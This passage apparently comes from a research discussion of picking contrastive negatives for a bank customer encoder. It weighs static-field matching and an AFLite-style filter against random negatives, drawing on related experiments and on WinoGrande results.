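Dropping negatives from random batches would be wasteful, however, because finding 255 full matches would take about 2.55 million random draws. In a bank with a million customers, about 100 share any given set of values, so it would be easier to look up those customers and take several windows from each. The static-only model would still help identify which fields need matching, particularly when fields overlap or some values are much more common than others.

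None of these papers applies such a filter to contrastive negatives, so the support for it comes from the calculation and related experiments. In the closest experiment, Han and colleagues' payments model caught far more risky transactions with similarly active candidates than with random ones. However, they matched candidates on activity rather than static fields, and they chose that criterion themselves instead of using a filter model. Ziarko and colleagues' puzzle results also support matching, but they drew their negatives from the same game.

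The objections to AFLite would apply here too. Two customers of the same age and occupation at the same branch may have equally plausible next weeks, and even a perfect model could not tell which week was the real one. Such candidates resemble the sentence pairs on which annotators disagree. RoBERTa failed to learn from the filtered WinoGrande problems alone, which is a reason to keep some ordinary negatives in each batch.

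The filter also removes only the cues that its model can detect, so the encoder could still recognise customers by their habits. If the bank gave the filter model a summary of those habits, the surviving negatives would match on habits too, but training would then do little to make the encoder represent the habits that a fraud model needs.
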